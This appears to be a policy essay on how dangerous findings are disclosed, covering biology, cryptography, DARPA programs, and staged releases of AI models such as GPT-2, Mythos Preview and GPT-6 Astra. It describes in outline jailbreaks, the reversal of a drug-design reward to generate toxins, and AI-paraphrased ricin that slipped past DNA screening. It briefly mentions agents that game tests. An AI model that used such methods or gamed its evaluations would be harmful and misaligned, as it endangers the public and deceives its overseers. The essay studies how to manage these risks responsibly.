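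The warning about mirror bacteria was published in full after private consultation. It is an attention hazard, because a malicious reader could learn from it that mirror bacteria might make a terrible weapon. But that reader would still need years of work and a very good laboratory. Funders and scientists could act on the warning at once by not starting the research, which they couldn't do without knowing about the danger. Publishing early therefore seems to have been right, though it would be much harder to defend if the bacteria were a year away from being made.

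### US policy in late 2026

The US government has since shifted its attention from finished papers to the funding of experiments. It wrote its first general policy on dual-use biology during the H5N1 dispute, and a broader one was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May the White House issued an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a germ or toxin more dangerous.

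The deadline passed without a replacement. In September, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The replacement appeared in July 2026, about ten months late.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A footnote, published about 19 months after the warning in *Science*, adds the creation of mirror organisms. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, interprets the policy as prohibiting work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and welcomes the footnote.

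Scientists have to assess their own proposals first. If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, a committee at the scientist's institution must weigh the risks and benefits. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If funded research unexpectedly turns dangerous, the scientist must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

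The policy is much weaker on publication. A plan for reducing a project's risks can include telling a journal about the work before submitting a manuscript, and journals "should consider" setting up review procedures. But the policy gives the national review body no power over manuscripts. This makes some sense, because preventing a dangerous experiment also prevents a paper on its results. But review before an experiment helps less if the danger only becomes clear from the results.

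Privately funded research is mostly outside the ban. Institutions that take federal money must watch for dangerous projects funded by others and report them once a year. Institutions without federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. A project like the horsepox synthesis, which a company funded at a Canadian university, could still go ahead, even though the policy's seventh outcome describes it almost exactly.

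Work done entirely on a computer is also exempt, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A team can train an AI model to design new viruses, and the ban applies only if somebody proposes to make one. The White House's science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). It makes sense to apply the rule in the laboratory, since a design alone can't infect anyone. But once a dangerous design is public, the rule works only if everyone who reads it is subject to US funding conditions.

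Most of this is not yet in operation. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for that guidance, in a list of rule changes called *Immediate*. NIH says in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that projects it has identified as potentially dangerous will remain paused until its own requirements are in place. Some of those pauses began in the spring or summer of 2025, so some scientists have waited well over a year for the rules that will decide whether they can continue.

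The government is also tightening control over materials. From 13 July 2027, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, and from October 2027 the same rule will apply to machines that make DNA. The checks will apply to somebody trying to order a virus in pieces, whether or not the instructions for making it are public.

### The conditions that made review work

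The table compares these arrangements with the ones for software flaws and jailbreaks.

| Field | Recipient | Legal force | Usual delay | Who may refuse | Does a fix exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1940–45 | Breit's committee | None at first | Years | Authors and journals | No |
| Nuclear weapons data since 1946 | US government | Federal law | Indefinite | Nobody, legally | No |
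| Cryptography from 1981 | NSA | None for the review itself | No fixed period | Authors | Yes, a stronger code |
| Altered viruses | Funder, advisory board and journal | Funding conditions, and export law in some countries | About seven or eight months for H5N1 | Journals, and scientists with other funding | Partial, through vaccines and monitoring |
| Software flaws | Maker or coordinator | Mostly voluntary | 45 to 90 days | Makers and finders | Usually |
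| AI jailbreaks | Developer | A contract, if the finder signs one | No standard | Finders who haven't signed | Partial |

Breit's committee had the best conditions for review before publication. Few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all the important American papers went through one journal, and because of the war, almost everyone believed the danger was real. Authors could expect credit later. Anyone who obtained a paper would still have had most of the work to do, because a reactor required tons of uranium and a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

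The H5N1 review had some of the same advantages. It involved two teams, and NIH had funded both, so NIH's opinion mattered to them even though the board's advice wasn't binding. Making the virus also required a secure laboratory and people who knew how to work in one. In the horsepox case, a private company funded the work and the main material arrived by mail, so the remaining check was review by whichever journal received the paper.

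Cryptography met almost none of these conditions. A new code needs no special equipment, and anyone who understands the paper describing it can use it. Researchers worked in many countries, and those who disliked the NSA's terms could find other funding.

Parts of AI research resemble each of these situations. Only a few companies can afford the computing power needed to train the most capable models. If they discovered a dangerous training method, they could agree to withhold it much as the physicists did, with the same risk that one of them would refuse. Agreeing may be harder for the companies, because they compete for customers as well as for credit, while the physicists had a common enemy.

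Jailbreaks are more like cryptography, since finding one takes only an account and some patience. AI researchers can post their papers online, so no editor can withhold them as the *Physical Review* did in 1940. AI also has no dominant funder like the NIH. The largest developers pay for their own research, so a government can't control it by attaching conditions to funding, its main tool for controlling dangerous biology.

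The need for scarce materials only partly limits who can misuse published AI findings. Computing power limits who can train a large model, but running a copy from published weights takes far less of it. Using a jailbreak, a prompt that makes an existing chatbot misbehave, takes even less because the developer supplies the computing power. A government could restrict chip sales, as it restricts uranium, to slow down someone who wanted to repeat a training method, but this wouldn't stop anyone from using a published jailbreak.

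The physicists' arrangement for credit would be easy to apply to AI, since a journal or conference could certify the date of a withheld paper without any law, common funder or control over materials. But it wouldn't have satisfied Joliot-Curie, who was offered the chance to have his manuscript dated and still expected somebody else to publish first.

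## DARPA as founder, funder and reviewer

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reviews publications only from the people it pays, so other researchers can't rely on it to review a dangerous AI finding before publication. It is part of the US military and does most of its work by paying universities and companies, including for a good deal of AI research. It also founded CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws.

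### The Morris worm

At 5 p.m. on 2 November 1988, researchers at Cornell University noticed an unknown program on their computers. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, had written it. By 9 p.m. it had reached a dozen more universities, laboratories and other sites. According to Claims Journal (2015), it hit about 6,000 computers.

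By the next day the network had slowed so much that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM. Programmers at MIT, Berkeley and Utah were analyzing the worm, and each group understood part of it. Two computer scientists at DARPA, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, led the response for 72 hours, checking fixes and passing them on.

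Six days later they sent the head of DARPA a confidential memo recommending a permanent team staffed around the clock. On 14 November Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, ran into Larry Druffel, who headed the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start the team there. DARPA announced it on 6 December as the Computer Emergency Response Team.

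Scherlis says the founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public. They also expected other teams to follow, since nobody would trust a single team enough. The Carnegie Mellon team later built secure channels to about 800 software developers.

DARPA put the team at a university instead of keeping it in-house, which probably made it easier for companies to report embarrassing flaws, even though the military was paying. DARPA also acted strikingly fast, but the worm had just shown everyone why they needed such a team, and it is harder to persuade people with a warning about an attack that hasn't happened yet.

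### What DARPA can stop its researchers from publishing

In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which still governs how openly scientists can publish government-funded research. It protects "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, but not industrial development, design or production, whose results companies and governments ordinarily restrict.

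In *Fundamental Research*, DARPA promises to attach no publication restrictions to fundamental research awards, except when national security requires control. It also makes exceptions in rare cases where the work would probably reveal how a military system performs or how to manufacture something unique and critical to defense.

For everything else, a contract clause lets researchers share what they develop among themselves but requires written approval from DARPA's Public Release Center before they show it to anyone else, according to DARPA's *Public Release*. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025) states that the government alone decides whether a project counts as fundamental. The two sides therefore settle most questions about openness when they sign the contract, before anyone knows the results.

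DARPA's *Public Release Submission Form* (2025) describes the review process. Suppose a company working for DARPA is building an AI system that attacks computer networks and wants to present a paper at a conference. The company first checks the paper against the government's classification guides and confirms that publication poses no risk to national security. The lead contractor then sends the paper to the Public Release Center.

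The program manager, the DARPA official in charge of the project, certifies that the paper is technically accurate. The public affairs and security offices then review it at the same time, looking at policy, security and arms export rules. DARPA aims to finish within 15 business days of the certification. The approval covers only that paper, so DARPA reviews a chart again if the company reuses it in a later talk.

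This process is a poor way to get advice about a dangerous result, because researchers have to vouch for the material before they submit it. If the material isn't fit for the whole world to see, DARPA tells them to contact the program manager instead. In practice, a dangerous finding made inside a DARPA project therefore goes to one official, who knows the work well and also wants the project to succeed.

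Basic research is normally exempt from the review, and so is most applied research that academics do on campus. DARPA "strongly encourages" exempt researchers to show their papers to the program manager before publication but doesn't require it. A university team doing exempt research could find a jailbreak that works on every major chatbot and post it the same day. To intervene, DARPA would first have to hear about the finding. It would then have to rely on its broader exception for national security, because the jailbreak would reveal nothing about the performance of a military system.

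### The poliovirus synthesis

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and his colleagues at Stony Brook University announced in *Science* that they had made poliovirus from scratch, with DARPA funding. They took the virus's genetic sequence from a public database, ordered short pieces of DNA by mail and joined them together. The virus paralyzed mice. Critics accused the scientists of showing terrorists how to make a virus, while Wimmer thought people needed to know that it was possible.

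The case shows that a funder can do little once the work is finished. DARPA's present rules would normally exempt a university project like this one from review. Even if DARPA had blocked the paper, the sequence would still have been public and the DNA still for sale. Another laboratory could have done the same experiment with other funding. DARPA had much more influence earlier, when it was deciding whether to fund the experiment.

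### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA also pays people to build defenses. In 2023 it announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The organizers planted flaws in copies of real programs and tested the systems on those copies. Seven teams reached the final, where their systems searched 54 million lines of code.

The semifinal counts below come from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which gives the number of challenges. The counts for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

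| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

In the final, the systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful task cost about $152. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the 18 real flaws are a useful check. The teams produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs, and none for the six in C programs.

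The real flaws posed a disclosure problem for DARPA because other people were using the affected software. After the semifinal, the organizers reported the one real flaw, found in the database program SQLite, under SQLite's own rules. When DARPA presented the results of the final, it gave only counts of the real flaws and promised more information once disclosure was complete.

Woeste describes in *Hack to the Future* how the organizers then reported the flaws. The Open Source Security Foundation, which was advising the competition, brought in Woeste's organization, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund. The fund hired a security firm, Ada Logics, to reproduce each flaw before anyone reported it. Maintainers of open-source software already get many worthless reports, and the organizers didn't want to add to them. In several cases they sent a patch with the report.

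Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues, more than DARPA's 18, perhaps because some of the 27 turned out not to be security flaws. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, don't treat a crash as a security problem because they warn users to expect errors of any kind when it processes a file. Other projects had already fixed their flaws. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had given their testing tools to the projects early, and the tools found the same bugs again before Ada Logics finished checking them.

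This is about the best example of DARPA handling dangerous findings from AI. It worked because DARPA left the reporting to people who knew the maintainers, and because each flaw had an owner who could fix it. The same arrangement would be less useful for an attack that works on many AI models and has no known fix.

DARPA also required the finalists to release their systems as open source, although attackers could use them to find flaws too. The risk seems reasonable here because the systems also write patches, and maintainers with no money can use them. However, defenders benefit only if they make the effort to use the systems.

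Many of them have been slow to do so. After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software, and it tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA also introduced the teams to companies that run critical infrastructure. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third, said these introductions had "varying degrees of success", and his company had signed agreements with fewer than five such organizations. Some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. If DARPA's introductions often fail, strangers who email these companies will probably have even less success.

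### Fake media and AI Forge

DARPA has also paid for defenses against fake images and video. It started the Media Forensics program in 2016 and followed it with Semantic Forensics, which looked for mistakes in meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a computer-generated face. In 2024, as the second program neared its end, DARPA published a catalog of the detection tools.

Programs like these could help someone who finds a new way to fake video and doesn't know whom to warn, because DARPA has already vetted the researchers it funds. That person would still have to contact the researchers directly.

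DARPA's main current program on AI safety and security is AI Forge, which it runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead such a program. DARPA's document *AI Forge* (2026) is based partly on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. It presents problems that DARPA thinks companies neglect because solving them brings no quick profit.

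DARPA groups these 15 problems into three areas: understanding how models reach decisions, keeping them under control, and making them resist attack. One problem is to build a secure enclosure for an AI agent on the assumption that the agent can't be trusted. Another is to design tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use, since a capable agent may notice that it is being tested and game the result. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

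AI Forge is a university program for new research, so it has no channel for reporting what somebody has already found. When DARPA asked in June 2026 who wanted to take part, each university could send one authorized response, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. In August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. If the projects start, university researchers will get access to very capable models and will presumably discover some alarming things about them. The researchers will at least know people at the AI companies and in government whom they can tell.

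### A stranger with a dangerous result

A graduate student with no DARPA funding who found a cheap way to remove the safeguards from many AI models could not use DARPA's public-release review, which accepts only material from research the agency has funded. DARPA's other routes are for people seeking funding.

The most suitable route for an AI researcher was the Information Innovation Office's open call for proposals, which ran from November 2025 to November 2026. An applicant first sent a short abstract, and DARPA promised to say whether it was interested and, if not, why. Few of the AI developers' own channels promise such a reply. The call was open to foreigners, and applicants applied through a system that DARPA considers secure enough for sensitive unclassified documents.

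But applicants couldn't propose work they had already completed, so a finished attack didn't qualify, however dangerous it was. The student could have proposed a new project, such as a defense against her own method. DARPA would then have judged it on scientific merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, plans for resilient software and realistic costs, in that order. Part of that mission is to prevent technological surprise, so she would have had a decent argument that her project contributed to it. A reviewer who agreed that the attack was dangerous could still have rejected the proposal because the defense was weak.

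That call stopped taking abstracts on 1 November 2026. The Defense Sciences Office, which covers a wider range of science, will accept them until 27 August 2027, according to DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA*. An earlier version of the office's call excluded research that mainly improves on existing practice.

The student could also write to a program manager, as DARPA recommends doing before submitting a proposal. It suggests framing the message around the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions named after a former director, the first of which is what the researcher is trying to do. In a guide for applicants, DARPA encourages emails, phone calls and meetings, and describes small projects of three to nine months that test whether a doubtful idea could work. It also explains whom to contact if a manager doesn't reply.

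A program manager is probably the best person at DARPA to tell about a dangerous finding. The right one would understand it and know which officials to call. But a program manager's job is to find and run research projects, so one who isn't looking for a new project has little reason to answer. A researcher who gets no reply can't conclude that her method is harmless.

DARPA's *Contracts Management* says the agency does "not encourage" unsolicited proposals. People who can't find a suitable call for proposals are referred to a contact form, and the contracts office then helps them determine whether their proposal is appropriate. A 2024 copy of DARPA's *Contact Us* lists ways to reach the agency for journalists, people seeking funding and general inquiries.

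None of these pages describes a process for receiving warnings about dangerous AI results. DARPA may have private arrangements, and an official who gets an alarming email may well pass it on. But an outsider can't count on anyone at DARPA being responsible for reading her warning, judging the danger and telling those who could reduce it.

She also has to consider how DARPA might use the method. Its Information Innovation Office funds both attack and defense in cybersecurity, and it aims "to surprise adversaries". A program manager might reasonably want to develop a new attack, much as the NSA had its own uses for weak codes. The researcher could limit this risk by describing what the method does and which models it affects, and withholding the details until she knows who will see them.

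Most findings are better reported to the affected developers and CERT/CC before DARPA. The developers can change their models, and CERT/CC has staff whose job includes reading reports from strangers. After that, DARPA is worth approaching for money to build a defense, especially if the developers say they don't have one.

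## AI results shown to defenders and governments before release

DARPA has no public channel for warnings from strangers, so people who wanted to show a dangerous AI result to outsiders before releasing it have had to choose the outsiders themselves. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. Researchers and companies have since done it with toxic molecules, redesigned proteins and two AI models that are very good at hacking. They delayed release by a few weeks to more than a year, and the benefit depended mostly on whether someone could use the time to fix something.

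### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. That version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

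Meanwhile, OpenAI let four academic groups work with the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether readers believed its news stories, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism center studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the contract OpenAI offered its partners. Partners couldn't pass the model on, had to report to OpenAI every four weeks, and had to send it any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The contract gave the partner unlimited liability and OpenAI very little. Because these contracts took a lot of negotiation, OpenAI suggested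 that laboratories could instead vet a researcher once and give her several models on the same terms. It also noted that every extra partner made a leak more likely.

In the Cornell study, readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, about the same as real *New York Times* articles. A later test without hand-picking found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. So after the 774-million version was released in August, withholding the largest one probably didn't prevent much deception.

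OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples came from people. On a website where machine-written text is rare, most of the posts it flagged could be false alarms. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of a site's 10,000 posts, and the detector misjudged 5% of both human and machine posts, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 495 that people had written. Large platforms also rely heavily on signals they could monitor without access to GPT-2, such as how fast an account posts and which accounts share an internet address. Nine months' notice was therefore of limited use to the companies best placed to stop misuse.

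OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's explanation of why it was being careful seems to have created a small attention hazard.

Critics had accused OpenAI of overstating the danger. By November, OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse" and said that less skilled attackers were not as immediate a threat as it had thought, though it couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. This doesn't settle the argument, because a successful delay would also have led to little misuse. A student in Munich made his own copy of the model and decided against publishing it after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published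 a similar model in August, partly to show that it could. Anyone could therefore get something like the full GPT-2 for the last three months of the delay. OpenAI still saw no large-scale misuse, which favors the critics, at least about this model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that staged release has no standard timetable and that research on a system's social effects can take from weeks to years, so the nine months were not unreasonable. OpenAI's partners did produce such research, but it was less clear who was supposed to act on it.

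### The toxic molecules

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, published a warning about their own software. The software proposes new molecules that might make good drugs, and it normally penalizes any that it predicts will be toxic. The team reversed this so that it rewarded predicted toxicity. The software then generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. Nobody made any of the candidates, which included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

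Urbina's team did the experiment for a conference run by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Chemical weapons specialists therefore heard about it before most people did. The team left the operational detail out of the published paper.

It was easy to decide to withhold the list of possible poisons, which has little value to anyone trying to prevent poisoning. The idea of using the software to find them was harder to contain because it fits into one sentence. Anyone who works with this kind of software could have thought of it, but Urbina's team used it every day and apparently hadn't until the conference invitation arrived, so a malicious chemist might have overlooked it too.

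Still, it is hard to see who could have used a longer private warning. No patch can stop someone with his own copy of a program from changing what it rewards. Companies that offer such software online can check their customers' identities, and suppliers can watch for suspicious orders of ingredients, but many separate companies would have to do this, and they would need to know why. Chemists who had never considered the problem most needed the warning, and only a publication could reach them.

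The danger may also be smaller than it appears from the numbers. According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but nobody tested whether the molecules were as toxic as predicted. An attacker would still have to make one, which takes skill and could easily be fatal to the attacker.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

A biologist who needs a particular protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers check who the customer is and use software to screen the order for similarities to the sequences of known toxins and germs.

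In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that biosecurity screening software no longer recognized it. The new version would have a different sequence but a similar shape, which largely determines what a protein does. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

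Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer. Two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test their screening on them. Up to 100% of the versions got through, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, entered 10,000 versions of a toxin, and the program caught almost none of them. "That's the moment where my heart froze up," he told The Tech in *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). In a larger study later, the researchers used three AI models to generate 76,080 sequences, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

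#### Whom the team told

Microsoft directly contacted the chief executives and chief scientists of the two DNA companies. Twist's chief executive quickly referred Horvitz to James Diggans, who ran the company's biosecurity program and recalls on Microsoft's podcast that he felt grateful and excited. Few people who find a flaw can expect such a quick and welcoming response, but Horvitz represented one of the world's largest companies and brought the data.

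At the workshop, Horvitz showed a paper on the ricin test to Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, which advises the US president. McKelvey told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." The team instead shared it with a few trusted contacts, including some in government.

Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's own security staff, who pointed the team to the emergency response model that DARPA had started after the Morris worm. The team treated the weakness like an unpatched software flaw. Beal asked who could safely be told about it. The team reasoned that it could include anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because Beal saw no point in trying to keep the information from them.

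This test is a practical way of asking whether an attacker would have the knowledge anyway. A skilled person with bad intentions passes it as easily as anyone else, so it is more useful for deciding whom there is no point in excluding than for deciding whom to trust.

#### What the fix did

The team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity groups. Horvitz and Wittmann acted as attackers, generating sequences that were hard to detect, and the software makers adjusted their programs to catch them. The Tech reports that the patched programs identified almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences. Microsoft says the patch went to DNA companies around the world. There was already a network to send it through, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that Diggans chairs and that has more than 40 members in 10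 countries.

The redesigned toxins were never made, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Researchers have since tested the same approach in a laboratory with harmless proteins, and found evidence that current AI tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that still works and also gets past the patched software. A protein that has changed enough to avoid detection may have changed too much to function. This is reassuring about the patched software, but less so about the old software, which presumably missed versions that had changed less.

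An attacker might also order a gene in small pieces and join them later. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 redesigned sequences into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through four patched programs. Two of the programs reliably recognized fragments a quarter of the length that companies should check under 2024 US guidelines. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both improved.

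The results call for some caution. The researchers chose only sequences that at least three of the four programs had already caught whole, so the test shows little about sequences the programs had missed. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use the software. The researchers also identify each program only by a number, which keeps attackers from looking for DNA companies that use the weakest one, but it also means those companies can't tell which program to avoid.

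The ten months of secrecy produced a real fix, but it may not last. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI tools improve, because a future tool might design a working toxin that resembles nothing in the database. Software that predicts what a protein does would help, but none is ready for everyday use. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre made a similar point when the first study came out.

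The patch also has no effect at a company that doesn't screen its orders. An open letter published by GEN calls for American lawmakers to require screening for DNA and for the machines that make it. The federal rule due in July 2027 covers only scientists with federal funding, so private buyers can still look for a less careful supplier.

### Tiered access to the data

After the patch was in use, the team spent weeks consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted everything published so that researchers could check the work and build on it, while others wanted much of it withheld. *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he didn't want the wrong people to reproduce it.

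The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive material in several tiers so that different readers can get different amounts. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the tiers, which range from low-risk summaries to the software itself. A university researcher who wants the sequences to test a new screening program, for example, tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she plans to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews her request, and if it approves, she signs an agreement not to pass the material on. The arrangement also has rules for releasing material once the danger has faded, and for handing it to another trusted organization if IBBIS closes.

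*Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted such an arrangement. The lack of one had been a reason to print the bird flu papers in full during the H5N1 dispute. IBBIS now also holds the data from the 2026 study of fragments.

Microsoft, whose scientists wrote the paper, paid for this arrangement with an endowment to IBBIS, the organization that decides who may check the paper. This is less of a problem than yearly funding would be, because IBBIS already has the money and doesn't have to please Microsoft to get more. But a critic who thinks the study is wrong still has to ask a committee for the evidence, and a member of IBBIS's staff co-wrote the paper.

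Tiered access can't hide the idea either. Anyone can read in the published paper that free AI tools could get toxins past the old software, and the team estimates that some people could repeat the experiment in hours. The restrictions mostly slow down people who couldn't do it themselves but could use somebody else's finished sequences. Slowing them down seems worthwhile, given that legitimate researchers can still get access.

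Microsoft calls this a two-year confidential project, but the team released a preprint on the process and its results in December 2024, about 14 months after the discovery and ten months before *Science* published the paper. The earlier release probably did little harm, because the joint work on the patch had had time to finish by then.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed Nicholas Carlini in March 2026, posed the same problem on a larger scale because so many organizations had flaws to repair. In early April, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public.

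The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic added more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or roughly 200 per partner. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they count every flaw found, whether or not it has been patched. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching the flaws is now the bottleneck, and it plans to shift its support to that work. A stolen list of several thousand unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

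Anthropic chose large suppliers as partners, which makes sense because a patch to Linux protects even people who have never heard of Glasswing, as long as they install it. By Anthropic's estimate, a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital that runs old equipment or its own custom programs benefits much less from a patch to someone else's product.

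Anthropic acknowledges that the first group included few organizations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries, which covered these industries better. Each must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, which is reasonable because anyone who broke into a partner's systems might be able to use the model. The requirements also tend to exclude small organizations with weak security, which may need the help most. The program had reached about 200 organizations, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need such tools.

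In June, the US government banned foreign use of two newer Anthropic models. This gave foreign partners another worry, because defenders can't plan repairs around a model they might suddenly lose.

The value of the head start depends on how soon Anthropic's rivals build comparable models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Once they do, attackers won't need Mythos Preview, and withholding it will have protected only the software patched by then.

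### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test Astra got through a browser's defenses and ran commands on the computer underneath. In another it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers through the usual disclosure process.

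OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Organizations in its Daybreak Access program got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI gave the public the model but restricted what it would do. The public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI gave the more advanced functions to a small group of "alpha testers" and planned to extend them to more defenders through a program named Daybreak Blue.

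Anyone with an Astra account can try to jailbreak it, while Glasswing's restricted access keeps outsiders from trying the same with its model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, so it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI has separate classifiers and account monitoring to catch some of these. But a small company could use Astra to repair its own code as soon as it got an account, while a similar company outside Glasswing had to wait for somebody else's patches.

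The refusals also hinder some defenders. A maintainer who receives many worthless reports may want proof that a flaw is real, but the public version won't write it. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

OpenAI's own safety work benefited most from the August delay. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, strengthened its monitoring and tested both. Outside defenders learned in August that something was coming, which might have helped them get a budget approved, but the announcement didn't identify any flaw for them to patch. They could start patching only once they had the model.

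OpenAI also chose the testers. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners were to get the most advanced functions, and OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Selling defense to people who need it is not improper, but it gives OpenAI a reason to choose a bank that might become a large customer over a volunteer who maintains a free program.

### Who could use the time

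The cases differ most in what the first recipients were able to do.

| Case | First recipients | Held back | Length of delay | Defender who could use the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four academic groups | The larger versions | Up to nine months | Researchers working on detection, though platforms had little to install |
| Toxic molecules | Specialists at a conference | Molecules and technical detail | Indefinite | Almost nobody |
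| Redesigned proteins | DNA companies, software makers and some officials | At first everything, later the sensitive data and code | About 14 months for the finding, indefinite for the data | Makers of screening software |
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, then about 150 more | The whole model | No fixed end | Owners and maintainers of software |
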